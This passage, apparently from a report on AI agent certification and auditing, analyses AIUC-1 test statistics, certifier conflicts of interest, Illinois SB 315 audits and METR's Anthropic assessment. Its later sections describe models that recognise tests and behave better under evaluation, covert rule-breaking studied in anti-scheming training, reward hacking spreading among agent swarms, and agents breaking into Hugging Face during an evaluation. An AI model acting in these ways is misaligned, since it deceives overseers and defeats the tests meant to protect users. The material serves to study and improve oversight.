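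Limebear estimates that certification takes four to eight weeks, while it can take up to ten according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page about a customer-service agent. The certificate is valid for twelve months. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter to keep it valid, and an auditor reviews all the controls again after a year.

The holder gets a certificate, a badge for its marketing and a report with a full breakdown of the results. The public learns much less. Limebear gives the number of tests and categories and concludes that the agents demonstrated "robustness for enterprise deployment", but doesn't mention how many tests they failed or how serious those failures were. A corporate customer who obtains the report can look up the pass and fail rates for each kind of risk, but someone talking to a synthetic voice on the phone is unlikely to see them. New York employers, by contrast,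 have to publish their impact ratios even when they are unfavourable.

A certificate for the platform also doesn't show that an agent a customer builds on it is safe. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, obtained a separate certificate for the voice agent that answers its enquiries. This took four weeks, and configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineers' time. According to Limebear, companies on the platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met. The rest can still matter a great deal, because they may concern what the customer's agent knows and is allowed to do. AIUC similarly warned the FSB that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured and controlled the product properly.

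The agent can change between tests. AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model, material edits to the agent's standing instructions, and other changes that shift its evaluation results by, for instance, 10 per cent. The company must run its own tests before it releases such a change. AIUC advised the FSB that the affected parts of a system should be reassessed after changes like these. But the outside tests in AIUC-1 run on a fixed schedule, so a company that switches models a week after a test could wait almost three months before an outsider tests the new one.

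### From test counts to failure rates

Published test counts differ. ElevenLabs's count is 5,835, while *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki page, gives a figure of more than 2,000 scenarios from the software company UiPath. Sensiba writes of "thousands of adversarial prompts". These figures are compatible, since an agent that can do more has more ways to fail. But AIUC's published requirements set neither a minimum number of tests nor a pass mark. So an agent that failed five tests and one that failed 500 could both truthfully advertise that they had undergone 5,835 tests.

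The most favourable assumption is that an agent passed every test. If the *n* tests were independent, the rule applied earlier to Lodger's 2,000 test questions gives the upper bound on its failure rate, *p*, at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the agent failed some tests, the bound is higher.

| Tests | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
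|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 5,835 | 0 | 0.051% | about 510 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.21% | about 2,100 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.3% | about 13,000 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the results reasonably well, not an estimate of the true rate. An agent that passes 5,000 tests without a failure may never fail, but the tests can't rule out 600 failures in a million conversations. To bring the bound down to one in a million, AIUC would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

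A buyer worried about one risk should look at the tests for that risk. If ElevenLabs's tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category had about 417 tests. Even if the agents passed all of them, the bound for a single category would be 0.72 per cent, 14 times the bound for the whole set. For leaks of personal data, say, this would allow about 7,200 failures in a million conversations of the kind tested.

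The formula also assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose AIUC wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the agent treated all versions of a scenario alike, the 5,000 prompts would provide little more evidence than 50, and the bound would be about 6 per cent. AIUC would help readers more by publishing the number of distinct scenarios than by increasing the number of prompts.

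Sensiba says that the company corrects the weaknesses found in testing before it receives the certificate. This is a good reason to test, because customers get a safer agent. But if AIUC then reran the same prompts, a clean result would partly show that the company had fixed the agent's responses to those prompts. The 3/*n* bound would apply only to new tests that the company had not seen while making its repairs.

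### Attackers and ordinary callers

Even 5,000 independent tests can bound the failure rate only for situations like those tested. Suppose Lodger, the tenants' chatbot, passes all 5,000, but 1 per cent of its real conversations concern a kind of tenancy that the testers left out. If Lodger misstates the law in 5 per cent of these, it gives 500 wrong answers in a million conversations, and another 5,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal them.

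The company influences what the testers look for. AIUC-1 requires it to write a risk taxonomy, a list of what could go wrong with its agent and how serious each problem would be, and that list sets the scope of most of the outside tests. This is reasonable because the company knows its product, but if nobody at Lodger's company thought of unusual tenancies, the testers may not either.

According to Limebear, AIUC models each simulation on a real AI incident, so its tests concentrate on known kinds of trouble rather than resembling an ordinary day's calls. Few people who ring a property site try to trick the agent into revealing another caller's phone number. The failure rate under attack can therefore be much higher or lower than the rate in everyday use. An agent that falls for 2 per cent of attacks might mislead one honest caller in 100,000, while another that resists every attack might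 regularly mishear house numbers on a bad line.

Adversarial tests are good at showing whether particular attacks work. A single success reveals a weakness, which the company can repair before a criminal finds it. A clean result is weaker evidence, because real attackers adapt. Suppose each new attempt has a 0.06 per cent chance of success, the upper bound after 5,000 clean tests. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The attacker can use the successful method again, probably with much better odds. AIUC-1's requirement to limit the rate of queries is therefore more important than it looks, because it slows down an attacker's search.

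Evidence about how an agent serves ordinary callers would have to come from its real conversations. An auditor could draw 5,000 of them at random from the agent's records and have people check them. The 3/*n* bound would then apply to the agent's work over the period sampled, provided that the checkers could recognise a wrong answer. Sampling real conversations would also avoid the problem that a model may recognise a test and act differently. If the auditor repeated this every quarter, the scheme would need an error budget to limit the chance that a poor agent passes by luck. AIUC-1 already mentions sampling outputs for review, but only as an example of how to meet its optional requirement on monitoring.

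### Who writes, tests, audits and insures

AIUC performs most of the roles in the scheme itself.

| Role | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors such as ElevenLabs |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Helping the client fill gaps | AIUC |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Auditing documents and controls | A firm that the client chooses |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
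| Selling insurance for the agent | AIUC, with traditional insurers behind it |

The auditors are the clearest outside check. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on 4 November. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards and certification company BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. This division of labour is sensible, since audit firms know how to check records and AIUC specialises in testing agents, but it means that AIUC itself produces the scheme's best evidence on AI behaviour.

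*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critique by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, also finds weaknesses in the auditors' position. The client chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, which can discourage them from examining the evidence closely. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the client also decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. (AIUC does have a definition, which it proposed for the FSB's glossary.) Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test.

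A more serious objection, which Zeltser cites from Zack Korman, is that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC's staff have spent weeks helping a client prepare, a failed test reflects partly on their own advice. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are banned from advising clients and are subject to outside accreditation. AIUC-1 has neither safeguard, although it requires certificate holders to keep records of their testers' independence. The partnership with the AICPA may add prestige, but it won't remove the conflict unless somebody else takes over one of AIUC's roles, such as the tests or the final decision.

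Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC disclosed to the FSB that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to its own scheme, because a blind spot in its tests would affect every agent it certifies.

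AIUC's funding creates a smaller concern. It raised $15 million in seed money from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it has since raised $40 million and that one of its founders was Anthropic's first product hire. AIUC may therefore have to judge agents built on Anthropic's models while having personal and financial ties to the company. These ties are not evidence of favouritism, and venture investors would lose money if the certificate lost its reputation. But they also expect growth, which depends on companies wanting to be certified.

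### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

AIUC's founders answer the conflict-of-interest objection by pointing to their insurance business. An insurer that passes a bad agent has to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary auditor keeps its fee. Rune Kvist, a co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Insurance Journal reported that the cost and availability of AIUC's cover depend on the audit results, so a company with a safer agent gets better terms. According to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, companies with riskier agents must correct the faults before they can buy cover.

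AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about AI developers in general. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors the developers choose, because insurers would put their own capital behind their risk assessments. The argument holds only if the assessor and the insurer are the same company, or at least share the losses.

AIUC may have much less at stake than an insurer usually does. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that AIUC issued its first policy to ElevenLabs with backing from traditional insurers, and GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with an AIUC co-founder, links the cover to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Mindgard writes that AIUC's exposure comes through commission and contingent commission, an extra payment that depends on how profitable the policies are. Mindgard sells security tests and so has an interest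 in the debate, but such arrangements are common in insurance.

As an invented example, suppose AIUC places 100 policies with a partner insurer for $4 million in premiums. It earns 15 per cent, or $600,000, in ordinary commission, plus another $200,000 if claims stay low. If one badly tested agent then causes $3 million in claims, the partner pays them, while AIUC loses the $200,000 but keeps the $600,000. AIUC still has a reason to test carefully, especially since the partner might end the arrangement, but the partner bears most of the loss. The partner therefore has a strong reason to examine AIUC's methods, and its experts may be the most independent reviewers in the scheme.

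Insurers also have a financial reason to be accurate only about losses that lead to claims. TBPN Digest reports that the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss. If Lodger's company had similar cover and the evicted tenant won damages, the insurer might have to pay. But a tenant who never discovers that Lodger's advice was wrong won't sue, and one who loses £40 probably won't either. An insurer could therefore profit from insuring a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice. It could also charge more to cover a risky agent, or exclude the most worrying risks from the policy, which is why Neely tells companies to ask their AI suppliers what the insurer has excluded. If a certified company buys no insurance, no insurer loses money if its certificate is wrong.

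Insurers can also misjudge risk when their own money is at stake. Before 2008 the American insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities. Defaults had been rare, and AIG badly underestimated the risk. When many defaults came at once, it needed a government rescue. Insurers of AI agents face a similar danger because many agents run on the same few models, so one newly discovered attack could lead to claims from dozens of certified companies in the same week. These insurers have also had little time to compare their prices with actual losses, whereas fire insurers have more than a century of claims to learn from.

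Those losses would be the best test of AIUC's argument. AIUC's submission to the FSB mentions no payout, failed application, suspension or withdrawal, but companies wouldn't usually announce one in a consultation response. The submission urges financial institutions to use common categories for AI incidents and near misses. It also recommends that the FSB's report include a case in which somebody restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system for lack of evidence, but offers no such case itself. If AIUC published how many agents fail its tests, how many certificates it has withdrawn and how much insurers have paid out for certified agents, buyers could begin to judge whether the insurance makes the certificates more accurate.

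## Independent audits of frontier developers and behaviour that tests miss

An AIUC-1 certificate covers a single agent, but many agents run on models from a few large developers. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require those developers to hire an independent auditor every year under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law largely follows those of California and New York, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

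### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of frontier developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. The company behind Lodger, the tenants' chatbot, trains no such model, so the law doesn't affect it.

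The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about any of this.

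Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 per cent in a test of cyberattack skills. A new model scores 55, and the developer releases it without them. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and followed its rule. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether 60 was a sensible limit, or whether a better test would have revealed more skill. If the developer raises the limit to 80, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor will check the developer's compliance against the new limit.

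The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore doesn't cover most of what users would call bad behaviour, such as invented legal advice.

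The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and requires no accreditation.

Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make them read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act mentions materials but not models, so an auditor who wants to run a model would have to argue that this is reasonably necessary. An auditor can probably complete the audit without running one.

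The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the method. The lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the copy to remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the responsible state agency also receive the redacted version. The Act allows redactions even when they ask for access, although another clause implies that they may sometimes hold an unredacted copy.

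Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement over a framework nobody checks. A developer that ignores its own framework or skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

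### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. Several of its more than forty contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and would benefit if developers bought more audits.

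| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
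| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Some of the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents | Repeats of the company's own tests; intensive attacks; checks that the tested model is the one in use | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
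| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the physical hardware, with inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; attacks on the verification tools | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test through the interface. They can find obvious dangers and obvious gaps in the documents, but they will miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company hides. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves and can catch carelessness or a flattering selection of test results. They still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Auditors can't expect to find most deliberate concealment until AAL-3, and by that level somebody other than the developer should be paying them.

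Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though both would need large investments. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit could therefore cost about as much as the maximum Illinois fine for a company's first failure to have an audit. SB 315 doesn't specify a level. The audit it requires overlaps with the organisational half of AAL-2, because the auditor examines internal controls and compliance with the company's own rules, but it includes none of the technical tests.

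An auditor can also be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The audited product is the best-behaved of many. A developer may run its public chatbot carefully while its engineers use an unreleased model with far wider permissions.
- The settings change afterwards. A new tool or a looser filter can alter behaviour although the model is the same.
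- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when software splits the request into a chain of harmless-looking steps.
- The product is secure but the laboratory isn't. A thief who steals the model's parameters can run it without any of the safeguards the auditors approved.

They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making. This brings them closer to ISO/IEC 42001, except that their auditors would also test the models. They also want each finding to state the assumptions it rests on and to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true.

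### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Many outside evaluations take place under private contracts that leave the developer considerable control over timing, scope and publication. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, addresses this. According to Bodkin and colleagues, evaluators use its checklist to show that their working conditions supported a baseline of independence, access and transparency. The access covers the AI system, data and documentation, but not the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

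AEF-1 therefore attests to the circumstances of an evaluation. An evaluator could meet every condition and run a poor test, or report that a model is dangerous. AEF-1 is still useful to readers, because a favourable result means less if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one. But an evaluator who can't interview anyone will find it hard to discover that a company's staff routinely ignore its written procedures.

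### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the deepest recent look inside a frontier developer, examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. METR, a nonprofit, issued no certificate, but its assessment shows what outside assessors can learn when a developer gives them access, and how much of what they learn reaches the public.

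Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees on the work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic supplied figures on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, analyses of how much AI sped up its work and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, this looks like AAL-2 for the organisation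 and rather less for the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
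| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the causes add up, a speed that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and disclose which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

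Readers can therefore check the weaker part of the argument. If they distrust the benchmark index, they can see that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and can consider METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. But they can't weigh the evidence that persuaded METR most, or judge whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way. METR itself wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to trust METR's judgement of it, much as it trusts a certifier's.

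Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how to do AI research faster would help others do it. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

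The assessment gave the public information that a confidential audit would have kept private. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

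Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic could have been planning it anyway.

One remedy for redaction is to let a second reader see everything. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the unredacted report and the power to inspect the audit itself. Illinois's SB 315 gives state officials no clear right to such access, and a report could satisfy the law with its best evidence redacted. An auditor there also has no explicit right to state how far each conclusion depends on what the developer removed, a right that METR secured by agreement.

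### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with full access to a model can be misled if the model behaves differently during tests. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as questions that are tidier than real ones, people with stock names, and company secrets left unprotected in the first folder the agent opens.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models spot such clues. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored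 0.92. Models and people both did better with transcripts of agents at work than with chats, which is unfortunate because auditors most need to test agents.

Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test. Experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

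These models are more than a year old, but the problem persists. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented its evidence clearly. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI news, one of METR's main reservations was that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment of whether the model's aims matched its developer's.

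A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises a share *d* of them and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate *f* in the other tests and in real use. The auditor will measure a failure rate of about (1 − *d*)*f*. If *d* is 90 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent, the audit finds 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the rate users will experience. If the model passes all 5,000 tests, only the 500 it didn't recognise are informative, so the upper bound discussed for AIUC-1 rises from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know *d* can't make this correction, and if the model recognises every test, the audit can't set an upper bound.

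These findings don't show that a model with a clean record is concealing bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave well for the same reasons it would elsewhere, but the auditor can't tell from its answers whether it did. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise. At AAL-2, auditors can also examine the model's internals for signs that it is holding back, and check whether its good behaviour persists when they change the clues that reveal a test.

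### Cheating that could spread between agents

Some behaviour doesn't appear in tests because the conditions that produce it are missing. Emergent behaviour, which nobody designed or predicted, appears only in certain conditions, at a certain scale or among many agents. A company that runs several hundred agents together may see behaviour that no test of a single agent would have revealed.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied one such case. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its checks without doing its job. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a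 teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating went on to cheat on new tasks.

Suppose a company runs 250 agents that each cheat on only 1 per cent of tasks when working alone, but often copy a cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. A certifier who tested any one of them alone would correctly report that it rarely cheated. The company would not learn from this report that cheating could spread once the agents saw each other's work.

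If each of the 250 agents does one task and has a 1 per cent chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Suppose also that each agent has four neighbours who see its work, and that 40 per cent of a cheater's neighbours copy it. The original cheater then leads an average of 1.6 others to cheat, and each of these, with three neighbours left to influence, leads another 1.2. Because these averages are above one, cheating can spread through much of the network. At a copying rate of 20 per cent, the second average would be 0.6 and most outbreaks would die out. These rates are invented, but in a group like this the copying rate matters more than the rate of unprompted cheating, and testing an agent on its own doesn't measure the copying rate.

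How agents act together already matters in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR investigated how the agents worked together, as well as their behaviour and reasoning.

A certifier could certify a group of agents as a whole, planting a cheating agent in it to see how many others follow. This would work for a fixed team of identical agents. But ten different kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 trios, and each may behave differently when the task or the number of agents changes. Agents from different companies also interact, such as when one books a hotel room from another, and these groups have no single owner who could apply for the certificate.

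It may be more practical to certify the limits on how agents in a group can influence one another. An auditor can check which agents can exchange messages, whether they share a memory, and whether one agent's accepted work becomes an example for the rest. A bad habit has fewer ways to spread when agents have fewer connections. The auditor should also try to break through the limits, because a misconfigured barrier can look correct in a diagram.

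### Claims about behaviour nobody foresaw

Whoever writes a test has to decide in advance what would count as a failure, so no number of tests can support a claim that a system will do nothing unforeseen. An auditor can support the more modest claim that if the system starts to do something harmful, people will notice soon and be able to stop it.

Monitoring in use is the most direct evidence for such a claim, because it covers real conversations and real groups of agents. A monitor doesn't have to be very sensitive to catch behaviour that recurs. If it detects only 30 per cent of cases and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten cases is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But if it can't detect a kind of behaviour at all, it will miss every case, however often the behaviour recurs.

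An auditor can test the company's monitor by planting transcripts of bad behaviour, including kinds the company doesn't know about, and counting how many the monitor flags. METR's home page lists exercises in which METR attacked the internal agent monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. The auditor should also check whether any activity goes unmonitored. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for instance, missed one because it left out a set of transcripts.

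Incident reports could extend this knowledge from one company to the whole field. SB 315 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-ins might not have qualified, since there are no reports that they hurt anyone and it is debatable whether the fourth category applied.

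The public won't see the individual reports, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029, the responsible agency will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined figures. Those figures may show that a type of incident is becoming more common, but a buyer won't learn which developer had it. The exemption makes some sense, because companies might define incidents even more narrowly if their reports were public. A certifier could still see the reports if it required its clients to send copies, along with accounts of any near misses.

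Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, could in principle reveal a tendency before anyone sees it in the model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues include some use of model internals at AAL-2 and comprehensive interpretability research at AAL-3. Interpretability is particularly valuable for detecting evaluation awareness, because outputs alone can't establish whether a model recognised that it was being tested. But researchers mostly find what they have tools to look for, so a clean result may mean only that they used the wrong tool. Examining one model's internals also won't reveal whether cheating would spread between agents, which depends partly on who can see whose work.

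Being able to withdraw a certificate quickly limits how long people rely on a wrong prediction about an agent's behaviour, though it doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Suppose an agent that handles 50,000 conversations a day starts to fail in 1 per cent of them. If the certifier discovers this at its next quarterly test, 90 days later, the agent will have failed in 45,000 conversations while certified. If an alarm suspends the certificate after two days, the number is 1,000. Brundage and colleagues' idea of findings that lapse automatically would be useful here. The certificate could list the events that would make it lapse, such as a new model, a failure of the monitoring system or an incident above a stated severity, and a public status page could show whether any of them has occurred.

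Some alarms would be false, and frequent suspensions would annoy certificate holders. A certifier that depends on their fees would be tempted to set the triggers high. Because suspending a certificate doesn't switch off the agent, it protects customers only if somebody acts on it, for example because a contract obliges the company to hand the work back to people until the certificate is valid again.

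## What earlier certificates did to the conduct of their holders

A certificate can help buyers find firms that already behave well, or it can lead firms to behave better. Researchers have studied both effects in older schemes, where outcomes such as spam and pollution are easier to count than an AI model's mistakes.

### Evidence from AI developers

There is little evidence on whether certification changes what AI developers do. ElevenLabs, a certificate holder, and Sensiba, a firm that sells audits, both describe companies repairing weaknesses on the way to an AIUC-1 certificate. If these accounts are right, certification improves some products. But both sources have an interest in certification, and neither compares certified agents with similar uncertified ones. A company preparing to sell to banks might have made the same repairs anyway. One employer reported in a survey that it had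 stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York because of the city's audit law, but this is a single response, and the employer was obeying a law rather than seeking a mark.

There is more theory than measurement on how certificates changed their holders' conduct. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (bad used cars) to developers' safety claims. If buyers can't tell a careful developer's product from a careless one's, they discount both companies' claims equally, and the careful developer can't recover what it spends on safety. Publishing more information may not solve this, because a developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs a list of them, which puts it at a disadvantage to developers that publish little.

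Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Seventy-three per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might welcome a reliable mark, but a survey of investors can't show whether developers would change their products to earn it.

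### When a mark separates good firms from bad

Suppose a certificate would bring a chatbot company £100,000 a year in extra business. The company behind Lodger, the tenants' chatbot, has already had its answers thoroughly checked, and would pay £40,000 for the audit and paperwork. A rival's chatbot often misstates the law. If the auditor only reads policies, the rival can hire a consultant to write some and get certified for a total of £45,000. Both companies would profit, so both apply, and the mark doesn't help tenants choose between them.

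If the auditor also tests the answers, Lodger's company pays £60,000, because testing is expensive. The rival would have to repair its chatbot first, which would bring its cost to £150,000. It would lose £50,000 by applying, so it does not apply.

| What the auditor does | Cost to Lodger's company | Cost to the rival | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads policies | £40,000 | £45,000 | Both |
| Tests answers | £60,000 | £150,000 | Lodger's company |

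A mark separates good firms from bad when only the good ones gain more from it than it costs them. If the certificate became worth £200,000, the rival would apply after all. That would be good for tenants as long as the rival could pass only by repairing its chatbot, because they would then have two good chatbots.

It would be much worse if the rival could fake its results. If faking costs £45,000 and the certificate is worth £100,000, the rival makes £55,000 unless somebody catches it. To make faking unprofitable, the penalty must exceed £550,000 if the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, and £5.5 million if it is 1 per cent. A certifier that rarely looks for cheating therefore needs very large penalties, which few certifiers can impose.

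Good firms may also have less to gain. A well-known housing charity with a reliable chatbot might attract only £30,000 of extra business with a certificate, because tenants already trust it, so it won't apply if the certificate costs £40,000. An unknown rival with a worse chatbot has more to gain, and it will apply if the auditor only reads policies. Economists call this adverse selection. The firms that most want the mark are disproportionately the bad ones, so a tenant who sees it has a reason to trust the chatbot less.

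### Web privacy seals

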